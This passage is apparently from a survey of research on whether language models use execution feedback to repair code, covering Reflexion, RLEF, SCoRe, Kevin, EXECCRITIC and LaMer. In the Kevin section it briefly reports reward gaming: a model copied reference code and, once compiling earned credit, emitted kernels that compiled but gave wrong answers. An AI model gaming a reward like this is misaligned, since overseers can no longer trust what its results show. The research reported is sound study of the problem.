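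Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of Reflexion to test it on 50 hard problems in the language Rust. The plain model solved 60% of them. Tests without reflections also gave 60%, reflections without tests gave 52%, and the two together gave 68%. This suggests that the model needed an explanation of the failure before it could use the test results, although the eight-point gain is only four problems. StarChat-beta, a weaker model, scored 26% with and without the method. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent showed no improvement after four tries. Shinn and colleagues concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of exploration, which a learned reinforcement-learning procedure ought to be good at.

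### Comparisons with fresh samples

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, carried out the first thorough equal-budget comparison. They arranged the attempts in a "repair tree". The model writes $n_p$ independent programs, and for each one that fails it writes $n_{fr}$ repairs, each with a short explanation of the bug. The full tree therefore contains

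$$k = n_p + n_p\, n_{fr}$$

programs, and the comparison is with pass@k for k fresh programs. Both methods could check every program against the full set of tests, so filtering helped both equally and any difference had to come from the repairs.

The differences were small. On APPS, a collection of harder programming problems, GPT-4 with repair beat fresh sampling by up to 8% in relative terms. GPT-3.5 barely gained, and only with large budgets. Code Llama, an open model from Meta, gained up to 10% on HumanEval but roughly matched or trailed fresh sampling on APPS. With small budgets, repair often did no better than fresh sampling and sometimes did worse. The split between first programs and repairs also mattered. Ten first programs with one repair each gave GPT-4 a success rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs, while two first programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the rate of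 22 fresh ones. It seems that repair works when at least one of the first programs is nearly right, and a variety of first programs makes that more likely. The overall results were similar when budgets were counted in tokens instead of programs.

Olausson and colleagues also noted that repair is hard to evaluate because models succeed at it most often on easy problems, which a fresh sample is also likely to solve.

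In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in dollars. They reran three well-known repair methods on HumanEval: Reflexion, LDB (which gives the model the program's intermediate values) and LATS (which searches a tree of alternative programs). They compared these with two simple methods that give the model no feedback. "Retry" gives the model up to five tries and stops when a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the sampling more random on later tries.

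| Method, all with GPT-4 | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best repair method at less than half the cost. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that debugging and reflection caused the gains attributed to them, though they said these techniques might help on harder tasks. HumanEval is poorly suited to detecting a benefit because GPT-4 already solved about 90% of its problems in one try.

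Neither study separates the effect of the feedback message from the effect of seeing the failed program. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) does so with a placebo. After a failure, the model got one of four prompts: the original problem again; the problem, the failed program and a notice saying only that it was wrong (the placebo); the problem, the failed program and real test output; or the problem, the failed program, real test output and a request to diagnose the failure first. Each model had up to eight retries on each of 378 MBPP problems.

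The smallest version of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the problems when prompted to start over and 68.8% with each of the other three prompts. Real feedback seemed to add 12.2 percentage points to the first attempt's score, but the result was still 6.1 points lower than when the model started over. The test output gave no measurable improvement over the placebo at any of the three model sizes tested, even though it quoted inputs from the tests used for scoring.

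The harm came from seeing the failed program. In 33% to 68% of retries that included it, the model wrote a nearly identical program, compared with 2% to 14% when it started over. Some near-copies may have included a useful one-character fix, but the lower success rates show that most did not. Verma calls this repetition "anchoring". It is also some evidence against the idea that these models run a learned reinforcement-learning procedure, because such a procedure should move away from a program that has just failed a deterministic test.

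However, these are small models, and the penalty was smaller for stronger ones. It was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the problems on its first attempt, and 1.9 points (too small to distinguish from zero) for one that solved 71%. Verma also mentions parallel placebo-controlled work on even smaller models that did find a benefit from real feedback. This may refer to *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), which argues that feedback helps by providing evidence that the program is wrong, and that rereading the code is not enough.

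### Diagnosis as the bottleneck

Models may get so little from a failed test because they can't work out what it implies. Olausson and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's own explanation of the bug with one from a stronger model, while keeping the faulty program and error message the same. At every budget, GPT-3.5 did better when it repaired its programs using GPT-4's explanations than when it used its own or sampled new programs. Code Llama also improved with explanations from stronger models.

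Sixteen programmers were then recruited to explain 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, with two assigned to each program. GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs for every explanation. With its own explanations, 33.3% of the repairs passed, compared with 52.6% with the programmers' explanations. On competition-level problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. The programmers rarely supplied any code, so GPT-4 was not just copying their answers. Of their 80 explanations, 7 were obviously wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. The programmers also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

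This is good evidence that poor diagnosis limited these models in 2023. Something similar may be true of agents outside programming. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) cites an experiment on ALFWorld tasks where the agent had got stuck. Replacing the agent's own diagnosis with facts a program extracted from the failed run raised the share of notes mentioning the right object from 0% to 86%.

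Even a good diagnosis does not always enable a model to correct its mistake. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal feedback on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. After each wrong answer, a second model that knew the correct one explained the mistake, and the scaffold removed the final answer if the explanation included it. The first model had up to ten tries. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four, and then scores levelled off below what full use of the feedback would have achieved. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points below that level.

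Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify Claude 3.7's remaining errors, and human annotators agreed with it on 96% of a sample. In 63% to 100% of the errors, depending on the task and the version of Claude, the feedback was clear and correct but the model failed to use it. Jiang and colleagues call this "resistance", which includes both ignoring advice and being unable to carry it out. Inability probably explains much of it. No model got above 20% on a task that applied hexadecimal rules to ordinary numbers, and a person could easily fail at that even with excellent advice. But models also ignored feedback they could have followed. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to one or two options that had already been rejected. Removing those options before choosing the next answer improved the scores, which suggests that part of the problem was the same anchoring that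 Verma found in code.

None of these tasks involved programming, where a model can run its corrected program and see whether the advice worked. The results still show that diagnosis is only one of several possible bottlenecks, especially on tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

### Tests that the model writes itself

Most real programs don't come with a full set of tests, but the model can write its own, as in Reflexion. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, object that Reflexion used the hidden tests to check each program before repairing it. This would protect correct programs from harmful edits. They removed that protection and compared several sources of feedback. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after two rounds of repair on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with far more tests.

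| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests | Model's own tests | Execution trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

Every model improved when it had reliable tests but got worse when it used tests it had written itself. The models wrote ten tests per problem. On HumanEval, 85% to 90% of the expected outputs in these tests were right, but only 45% to 59% of the sets of ten were entirely correct.

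The effect is worst on easy problems, where correct programs are common and so more of the reported failures are false alarms. Claude's first program was correct 89% of the time, and about 43% of its test sets contained an error. If the two were unrelated, a correct program would meet a faulty test in about 38% of cases (0.89 × 0.43), while wrong programs would cause failures in at most 11%. More than three quarters of the reported failures would then be false alarms, each of which could lead the model to break working code. On harder problems, more of the failures are real. With its own tests, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, when it was told only whether its program had passed. The other three models stayed level or got worse, and giving them details of the failures usually lowered their scores further, since a wrong expected output is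 more misleading than a wrong verdict.

The last column of the table shows a different approach, in which the model received the intermediate values of its program but no expected outputs or verdict, so it had to determine whether anything was wrong. This avoided most of the damage but improved the results little.

The problem persists in newer models. *VIBEPASS* (2026) tested 11 of them on fixing programs with subtle bugs. They succeeded 58.6% of the time when they saw only the problem and the faulty program, and 51.8% when they first wrote a test. A model that misunderstands a problem is likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding, so passing them is weak evidence that the program is correct.

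### Compiling and correctness

A compiler, which translates source code into a program that can run, gives far more dependable feedback than a test the model wrote itself, but it checks much less. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, gave 16 models 699 tasks in the language C, with up to five tries at each task and the compiler's error messages between tries. The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, from 48.2% to 78.8% for Code Llama 7B and from 92.0% to 99.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

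These numbers don't show that the programs became more correct, because a C program that does nothing will still compile. For most models, the similarity between their programs and the reference solutions hardly changed, though similarity is also a poor measure of correctness. Kjellberg and colleagues checked three tasks by hand for all 16 models. Their verdicts add up to 12 correct programs out of 48 without the compiler and 16 with it, while clear failures fell from 26 to 14. Most of the programs that stopped failing were therefore only partly correct. Code Llama 7B, despite its progress in compiling, solved none of the three tasks with or without the compiler.

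The errors that disappeared were mostly ones whose messages showed how to fix them. Calls to undefined functions (and missing main functions) fell by 87%, and syntax errors by 75%. Some of the other repairs had little to do with programming, because the models had first answered in Python or written no code. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with five fresh attempts, so the results don't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of trying again.

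### Newer models

Results from 2023 and 2024 understate what current models can do with feedback, but newer studies often lack the controls needed to show by how much. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025, including small ones of the kind that earlier work had found unable to repair their code. With up to four repairs, all seven improved, by 5 to 17 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP. Repair also did better relative to fresh sampling in more capable models. The models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of wrong outputs.

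The headline gains probably overstate how much the models learned from their errors. The error messages came from the same tests that decided the score. The largest gain on HumanEval, 17.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, started from a low first score, which Arimbur attributes to the model's written reasoning getting mixed up with its code. Correcting that only fixes the formatting. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists format correction, resampling and extra computation as effects that inflate simple before-and-after comparisons. Choosing problems because models failed them can also inflate the gains, since some improvement on such problems is likely even without feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found substantial gains, especially for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, on 32 problems chosen because models so often got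 them wrong.

*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) gives clearer evidence of real diagnosis. In this small case study, models wrote formal descriptions of a system, and a checker returned the exact steps where a description went wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 made an error at first and then repaired it completely. The smaller Haiku 4.5 received the same kind of feedback for three rounds and stayed at 6 out of 28. With so few runs per model, this is weak evidence for any exact ranking, but if extra tries alone were enough, Haiku 4.5 would probably have improved.

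Overall, filtering and ordinary debugging explain most of what the prompting experiments found. Models did best when the message named the fault and worse when they had to infer it, and they improved when a stronger model or a person inferred it for them. We would expect the same from a programmer of limited skill. The results don't rule out a more general procedure for raising a score, because these experiments mostly gave the model verdicts and error messages and hardly ever a graded score. Prompting a trained model also can't show where its debugging skill came from.

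## Training experiments: reinforcement learning on execution feedback

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to use feedback by training it on coding episodes and comparing it with the original model. RLEF, the method behind the remainder example, is the most thoroughly tested case. Before training, Gehring and colleagues' models did little better with feedback than with independent samples, and sometimes worse. After training, they did much better, though not all of the gain came from reading the feedback messages.

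### How RLEF trains a model

Gehring and colleagues trained on about 12,700 CodeContests problems, using episodes like the remainder example. The reward $r_t$ for the response at step $t$ is 1 or −1 if it ends the episode, depending on whether it passes all the tests, −0.2 if it contains no valid code, and otherwise 0. The small penalty is there because, in early runs, the model sometimes wrote invalid code in attempts before the last one. The algorithm then subtracts a second penalty for moving away from the original model:

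$$R_t = r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid c_t)}{\rho(a_t \mid c_t)}$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the response, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the current and original models assign to that response. The weight β was 0.05. This Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty helps keep the model from producing only a narrow set of responses.

PPO also needs an estimate of how well the episode was going before each response. A second network, the value function V, reads the conversation and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage of a response is the difference between what followed and what V predicted:

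$$A_t = \sum_{i \geq t} R_i - V(c_t)$$

Suppose one program has failed and the model now has a 20% chance of success. Leaving the penalties aside, V should be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. If the second program passes every test, its advantage is 1.6. The failed first program also gets a positive advantage, which is 1.2 if the chance of success was 40% at the start and V was therefore −0.2. Training therefore reinforces failed attempts that tend to lead to success, which could in principle include programs the model writes to gather information.

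Every token in a response receives the same advantage because V makes one prediction per response. When Gehring and colleagues had V predict separately for each token, the smaller model's final score was 13.7% instead of 16.0%.

The hidden tests matter even more in training than in evaluation, because if the visible tests alone decided the reward, training would make the model more likely to copy the expected outputs. With hidden tests, copying gets a reward of −1.

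### Results

The table shows the percentage of 165 CodeContests test problems solved with a budget of three programs and one submission (the 1@3 solve rate).

| Model | Independent programs | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

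For the 70B model, the advantage of revising over sampling afresh grew from 1.6 points to 9.8. For the 8B model, revising went from 1.1 points worse than sampling afresh to 6.5 points better. For comparison, AlphaCodium, an elaborate scaffold around GPT-4, solved 29% of the problems with five submissions chosen from 100 samples.

These figures may slightly understate how well independent sampling works. The models sampled with little randomness, so three independent programs were probably similar. But when Gehring and colleagues increased the randomness, the trained models still did better with several turns than with independent sampling. Five turns worked best for a given number of programs, although training had allowed only three.

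When the models could generate 100 programs and submit ten, training had a smaller effect. The 70B model's score rose from 50.3% to 54.5% and the 8B model's from 24.8% to 28.7%. The original models could evidently solve many of these problems given enough tries, and much of the effect of training was to reduce the number of tries they needed. Gehring and colleagues also suspect that training made the programs less diverse, which matters more when a model generates many of them.

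The models' use of feedback transferred only partly to other benchmarks. On HumanEval+, revising lowered the 8B model's score by 1.4 points before training and raised it by 2.0 points afterward. The 70B model's score with feedback rose from 75.0% to 80.4%, but its independent programs improved just as much, and revising added 1.8 points both before and after training. On MBPP+, a similarly extended version of MBPP, the gain from revising rose from 2.2 to 6.1 points for the 8B model and from 3.3 to 4.6 points for the 70B model.

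Training also changed how the models revised their programs within an episode. The original models often returned the same program even after feedback showed an error in it. The trained models made larger edits and recovered more often from every type of error. Larger edits would help even if the model ignored the details of the feedback, because a different program is more likely to pass than a copy of one that failed.

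### Feedback from the wrong problem

To check whether the trained models used the details of the feedback, Gehring and colleagues gave them feedback from unrelated problems. For each problem, they ran an incorrect solution to a different problem and put the resulting error message into the conversation. The scaffold still ran the model's own program on the correct visible tests and ended the episode when the program passed.

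The models repaired far fewer of their errors. Pass@1, here the chance that a single episode ends in a correct program, also fell. The drop was larger when the models had more turns. Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten episodes succeeds, fell only slightly.

Filtering can't explain the drop in pass@1, because the scaffold filtered programs the same way with real and random messages. The drop also counts against the loosest form of imitation, in which a model writes a better program simply because the conversation looks like a record of somebody fixing a bug. Conversations with random messages looked like that too. The result is consistent with ordinary debugging, a learned reinforcement-learning procedure, and imitation that matches particular errors to particular fixes, since all three use the content of the feedback.

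The small change in pass@10 suggests that, without useful messages, the models fall back on writing different programs until one works. Gehring and colleagues interpret it this way, and it means that diverse resampling makes a real contribution. But feedback could matter a good deal and still leave pass@10 almost unchanged. If a model solves a problem in 40% of episodes with real feedback and 30% with random feedback, pass@10 falls only from 99.4% to 97.2%.

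The test has a weakness, because a random message is worse than no message. A model that has learned to rely on its feedback may try to fix a fault that doesn't exist, so the drop in performance reflects both the loss of useful information and the harm done by false information. A bare notice of failure, like Verma's placebo, would have separated the two effects. Still, the trained models were clearly responding to the messages' content.

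### Simpler ways of training

Gehring and colleagues also tried simpler methods to get the same results. The scores for these methods are again 1@3 solve rates on the CodeContests test set, all with several attempts per problem.

| Method | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Examples of successful episodes in the prompt | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Supervised training on successful episodes | 10.0 | 27.2 |
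| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 10.9 | 32.9 |
| The same, plus a separate repair model | 12.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning on three attempts without feedback | 10.9 | – |
| RLEF | 16.0 | 40.1 |

The supervised training used 313,639 successful episodes from the original 70B model and didn't help. This is some evidence that imitating successful repairs is not enough, but the examples were probably poor. They came from a model that made little use of feedback, so many of its successes may have been lucky second tries.

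The repair model had a similar weakness. Its training data paired 1.48 million failed programs with correct solutions to the same problems, but the correct solutions were chosen at random, so a solution might use an entirely different algorithm from the failed program. Such a pair is an example of how to replace a program and provides little information about how to find its fault.

For the 70B model, the most informative comparison is with reinforcement learning on single attempts. This training included no feedback messages, yet it raised the model's score with feedback from 27.5% to 32.9%, which is 5.4 of the 12.6 points gained with RLEF. The other 7.2 points came only with training over several attempts.

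The run without feedback changed two things at once. After each program, the model received only a request to try again, and the episode no longer ended when a program passed the visible tests. Stopping at a passing program is a form of filtering, and filtering alone produced two thirds of the gain in the theory section's worked example. The 5.1-point gap between this run and RLEF therefore doesn't measure the contribution of the messages alone.

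Giving the trained models more test feedback made little difference. When the scaffold checked programs against up to 20 tests, including hidden ones, and reported up to eight failures, the 70B model rose from 37.5% to 40.4% on the validation problems. The 8B model gained 0.9 points on those problems and lost 1.6 on the test set. Extra tests also filter out more incorrect programs, so most of the remaining failures were probably on problems that the models could not solve even with good feedback.

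### Self-correction without feedback

Training can improve a model's second attempt even when it gets no feedback between attempts. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a method called SCoRe to train Google's Gemini models to answer a question and then reconsider. Before its second attempt, the model is told that there might be an error, but not whether there is one, and it sees no test results.

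On HumanEval, the trained model improved from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second, while the original model improved only from 53.7% to 56.7%. The trained model fixed wrong programs on 15.2% of the problems and broke correct ones on 3.0%. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the original model fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it reconsidered its answers, while the trained model improved from 60.0% to 64.4%.

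Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts did not teach the model to correct its answers. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to keep its first answer. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can score equally well on the training problems by correcting a poor first answer or by giving its best answer immediately and repeating it. They compare this to a known problem in meta-learning, where a network memorizes solutions to the training tasks instead of learning to use the evidence in its context.

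SCoRe works around this in two stages. The first stage rewards the second attempt while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two attempts and α is ideally greater than 1. Fixing a wrong answer therefore earns extra reward, and spoiling a correct one costs extra. Without the first stage, the gain between attempts on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2. Without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

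For the theory of learned reinforcement learning, this shows that training over several attempts doesn't automatically produce an inner loop. RLEF may have avoided this problem because its episodes continue only after a visible failure, when repeating the same program almost guarantees a reward of −1. In SCoRe's setting, the first answer is often right, so leaving it unchanged is a reasonable default. The same collapse could have affected RLEF's run without feedback, which used none of SCoRe's safeguards. If so, that run understates what a model can learn to do without feedback.

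*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes a method that falls between RLEF and SCoRe. The model predicts what its program will print on each test input, compares the prediction with the expected output, and then submits or revises the program. Training uses real execution results only early on, until the predictions can replace them.

### Does the history matter?

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that models can learn to revise code by imitation, without reinforcement learning over whole episodes. Whether a program is correct depends only on the problem, so the best next program is the same whatever the model has tried before. A model can also recover from any failed attempt in one step, by writing the correct program.

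μCode collects a model's attempts at programming problems and trains a second model, the verifier, to score them. It then takes the highest-scoring program for each problem and trains the first model to produce that program after every recorded history of attempts at that problem.

The argument is valid for a programmer who already knows the answer, but it doesn't settle the matter for anyone else. In a bandit problem, the best arm, like the correct program, is the same whatever has been tried before, yet a player who ignores the results of earlier pulls can do no better than chance. Those results help by reducing the player's uncertainty, and an error message does the same for a model that doesn't yet know which program is correct. μCode's training target also stays the same when the error message changes, so the method gives the model little direct practice in matching a fix to an error.

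μCode's results were modest. Without extra sampling, the 8B Llama model rose from 58.9% to 62.3% on MBPP but fell from 60.4% to 57.9% on HumanEval. Most of the larger gains came from generating several programs and selecting the best. When the trained 1B model wrote five programs at each turn, it scored 50.7% on MBPP using the visible tests and the verifier to select among them, compared with 37.9% using random selection. The untrained model scored 48.5% with the same kind of test-and-verifier selection, so training added 2.2 points and selection added about 13. Jain and colleagues found that μCode improved more from turn to turn than the methods they compared it with. However, they had only 374 training problems and tested no model larger than 8B, so larger experiments might turn out differently.

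### Credit for failed attempts

If history does matter, a failed program can be valuable for what it reveals. *MURPHY* (2025) builds this into GRPO. The model writes eight programs for a problem, and after each failure it writes up to eight revisions that take the feedback into account. A program's own score is the share of tests it passes, but in the main version of the method it receives the best score found among itself and its revisions:

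$$\tilde r(v) = \max\Big(r(v),\ \max_{u \in C(v)} \tilde r(u)\Big)$$

where $C(v)$ is the set of revisions of program $v$. Suppose one program passes three tests out of ten and a revision of it passes all ten. Another passes six, but none of its revisions do better. The first program receives 1.0 and the second 0.6, so training favours the one that scored lower at first.

The method beat the strongest alternative by up to about six points. The clearest evidence that it improved revision comes from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP. The trained model's first attempts were about as good as the original's (44.7% against 43.5%), but after three attempts it reached 62.0%, compared with 53.9% for the original. In other cases, better first attempts account for most of the improvement. Training raised the three-attempt score of OLMo 2, an open 7B model, from 46.0% to 52.2% on HumanEval,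 but it raised the first-attempt score by 8.3 points, so revision added less than before. None of these comparisons included fresh samples with the same budget.

Hübotter and colleagues used the content of the feedback more directly in training. The model rereads its failed attempt alongside the error message or a successful attempt at the same problem, and its new predictions for each token become the training target. The update can then single out the faulty line, which GRPO cannot do. This method worked well alone for stronger models, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model did much better when the training also included GRPO, probably because a model must already understand error messages to learn from them this way.

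### Training on measured speed

Kevin, the kernel-writing model from Baronio and colleagues, comes closer to the setting of a bandit, because its feedback includes a graded result. A kernel that gives wrong answers scores 0. A correct one scores

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

where the fraction is the speedup over a standard PyTorch implementation. Each attempt earns its own score plus discounted scores from later attempts, with the discount factor set at 0.4. If three attempts score 0, 0.8 and 1.5, the first earns 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.56 even though its kernel didn't work.

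Baronio and colleagues then gave three models the same budget of 128 kernels per task and divided it in different ways. The figures are the speedup of the best kernel found for each task, averaged over 100 new tasks.

| Model | 128 separate attempts | 32 episodes of 4 attempts | 16 episodes of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (QwQ-32B) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Trained on single attempts | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
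| Kevin, trained on several attempts | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

All three models did better when they revised, but Kevin gained by far the most. Filtering can't account for the difference, since every score is for the best of 128 kernels. This is stronger evidence than MURPHY's that training over several attempts improves revision itself.

Kevin improved on the model trained on single attempts mainly in speed, and only on a minority of tasks. With eight attempts per episode, both models produced a correct kernel on 82% of tasks and beat the PyTorch baseline on 43%. Kevin's kernels were at least 1.5 times as fast as the baseline on 20% of tasks, compared with 16% for the other model. These figures use the best of 16 episodes. In an average episode, the speedup was 0.40 for Kevin and 0.35 for the other model.

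The reward comes from the same measurements that the scaffold makes after each attempt, so the visible signal and the reward are almost the same. That makes Kevin a good candidate for learned reinforcement learning, but Baronio and colleagues did not test what happens when the speed feedback is missing or false. Kevin might have learned to keep a working kernel and try a bolder optimization each time, whatever the measured speed, which would produce the same table.

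The experiments also showed that this kind of training can easily reward the wrong behavior. A weaker 7B model often copied the PyTorch reference code instead of writing a kernel. The kernels it did write usually failed, so the copies were nearly the only programs to earn a reward, and training reinforced the copying. When Baronio and colleagues gave partial credit for code that compiled, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers. They switched to a stronger model, gave no partial credit and added strict checks against the use of PyTorch functions.

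*RLPF* (2026) also rewards measured speed and compares sources for the target speed. Targets taken from GPT-5.4's correct programs worked nearly as well as targets from expert code, but the trained model produced somewhat fewer correct programs.

### Training with generated tests

Agents that work on real software often have to write their own tests, which can do more harm than good. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents built on the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first reads a bug report and the faulty code and writes a test that must fail on that code. The scaffold then freezes the test so the second agent can't weaken it to pass. The second agent writes a patch without feedback and can then revise it up to five times.

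The table gives the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects.

| Source of the test | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (first patch only) | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Original Qwen model | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained test agent | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Benchmark's own tests | 69.4 | 77.6 |

The quality of the test determined whether feedback helped. Only 22.2% of the original model's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix. Training on 5,000 examples from a stronger model raised this share to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded tests that also distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones, then raised it to 62.2%.

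Tao and colleagues also trained a version of the repair agent without revision, which gives a fairly clean measure of the value of practice with feedback. The two versions' first patches were about equally good (68.7% without revision training and 68.3% with it), and both then received the same tests and the same opportunity to revise. Revision added 4.3 points for the version that had practised with feedback and 1.6 for the other. The total rise from 61.2% to 72.6% is harder to interpret, because the final system also used more computation, and 7.1 of the 11.4 points came from better first patches.

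In training, Tao and colleagues gave a reward of 1.5 for a solution on the first patch and 1.0 for a solution after revision. When they removed this difference, the success rate of first patches fell to 66.4%. RLEF also made the 8B Llama model's independent programs slightly worse, and Kevin did worse than the model trained on single attempts when neither could revise. A model that has learned to explore might well give up some quality on its first attempt, but first attempts could also get worse simply because training put less weight on them.

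Training did not protect the repair agent from bad tests. Tests from the original Qwen model lowered the untrained agent's score by 3.9 points and the trained agent's by 3.7, although both could submit a patch that failed the test if they judged the test to be wrong. The reward gave the agent little reason to learn to override a wrong test. A patch that passed the visible test but failed the official ones earned 0.2, and a patch that failed the visible test earned 0.1. In a variant where the training tests were also generated, a correct patch that failed a faulty test earned only 0.1, less than an incorrect patch that passed. The agent trained this way solved 70.9% of the problems, 1.7 points fewer than the agent trained with the benchmark's tests.

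## Training experiments: reinforcement learning across repeated attempts at one task

RLEF and EXECCRITIC reward a model for how one episode ends, so any skill at using feedback is a by-product. Other groups have trained agents directly to adapt. These agents attempt the same task several times and remember earlier attempts, and early attempts receive credit for later successes. This is the 2016 scheme with a language model in place of the recurrent network.

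### What single-attempt training leaves out

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at trying again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on math problems with one attempt each. They then gave it up to five attempts per problem, telling it only to try again after each wrong answer. On nearly 70% of the problems it failed all five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Publicly available models showed a similar pattern. After reinforcement learning, the share of distinct answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for one 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

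This happens because training concentrates the model's probability on a few answers. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, two independent attempts will both produce it 81% of the time. Single-attempt training doesn't penalize this repetition because the model gets only one attempt at each task.

When Liu and colleagues trained the model on episodes with several attempts, its accuracy over repeated attempts rose by up to 14%. The only feedback was still a request to try again, which gave no information about the mistake. The model had mainly learned not to repeat answers that had failed, a very simple response to reward.

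### How LaMer gives early attempts credit

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) introduces LaMer, a method that trains a model on series of up to three episodes. All episodes in a series start from the same state, and the series ends at the first success. After a failure, the model writes a reflection with a new plan. The next episode's context contains the earlier actions and reflections. Training also reinforces the reflection, using the next episode's reward.

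The return for the action at step $t$ of episode $n$ has two parts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

The first part, $g_t^{(n)}$, is the reward still to come in the current episode. The second adds the reward from each later episode $m$, multiplied by $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ (0.6 by default) for every episode in between. There are $N$ episodes, numbered from zero.

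A successful episode gets a reward of 10 and a failed one gets 0. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds, the returns for the three episodes are 3.6, 6 and 10, ignoring a small discount within episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the first two episodes a return of 0.

This can change which agent the training prefers. Suppose a cautious agent succeeds on 50% of first attempts but only 10% of second attempts, because it tends to repeat itself. Another agent explores more and succeeds on 45% of first attempts and 50% of second ones. Over two episodes, their average returns are

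$$10 \times (0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.1) = 5.3$$
$$10 \times (0.45 + 0.6 \times 0.55 \times 0.5) = 6.15$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning would favor the cautious agent, which scores 5 against the other agent's 4.5. Raising the discount factor towards 1 makes exploration even more valuable. In LaMer's experiments, a discount factor of 0.6 worked best for two of the tasks, while a higher value, such as 0.9, worked best for MineSweeper, where early moves reveal a lot about the board.

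Kevin's training used a similar sum for successive kernels within one episode.

### Results from LaMer

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, separately on several tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets in a small grid. In MineSweeper, it must open every safe cell on a six-by-six board with three hidden mines. The third task, WebShop, is the simulated shop on which Reflexion had failed to improve.

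The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO, a version of GRPO for tasks with many steps. At each update, GiGPO learned from 24 independent episodes per task, while LaMer learned from the same number grouped into eight series of three. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 2.5 |
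| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 13.5 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 3.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 30.3 |
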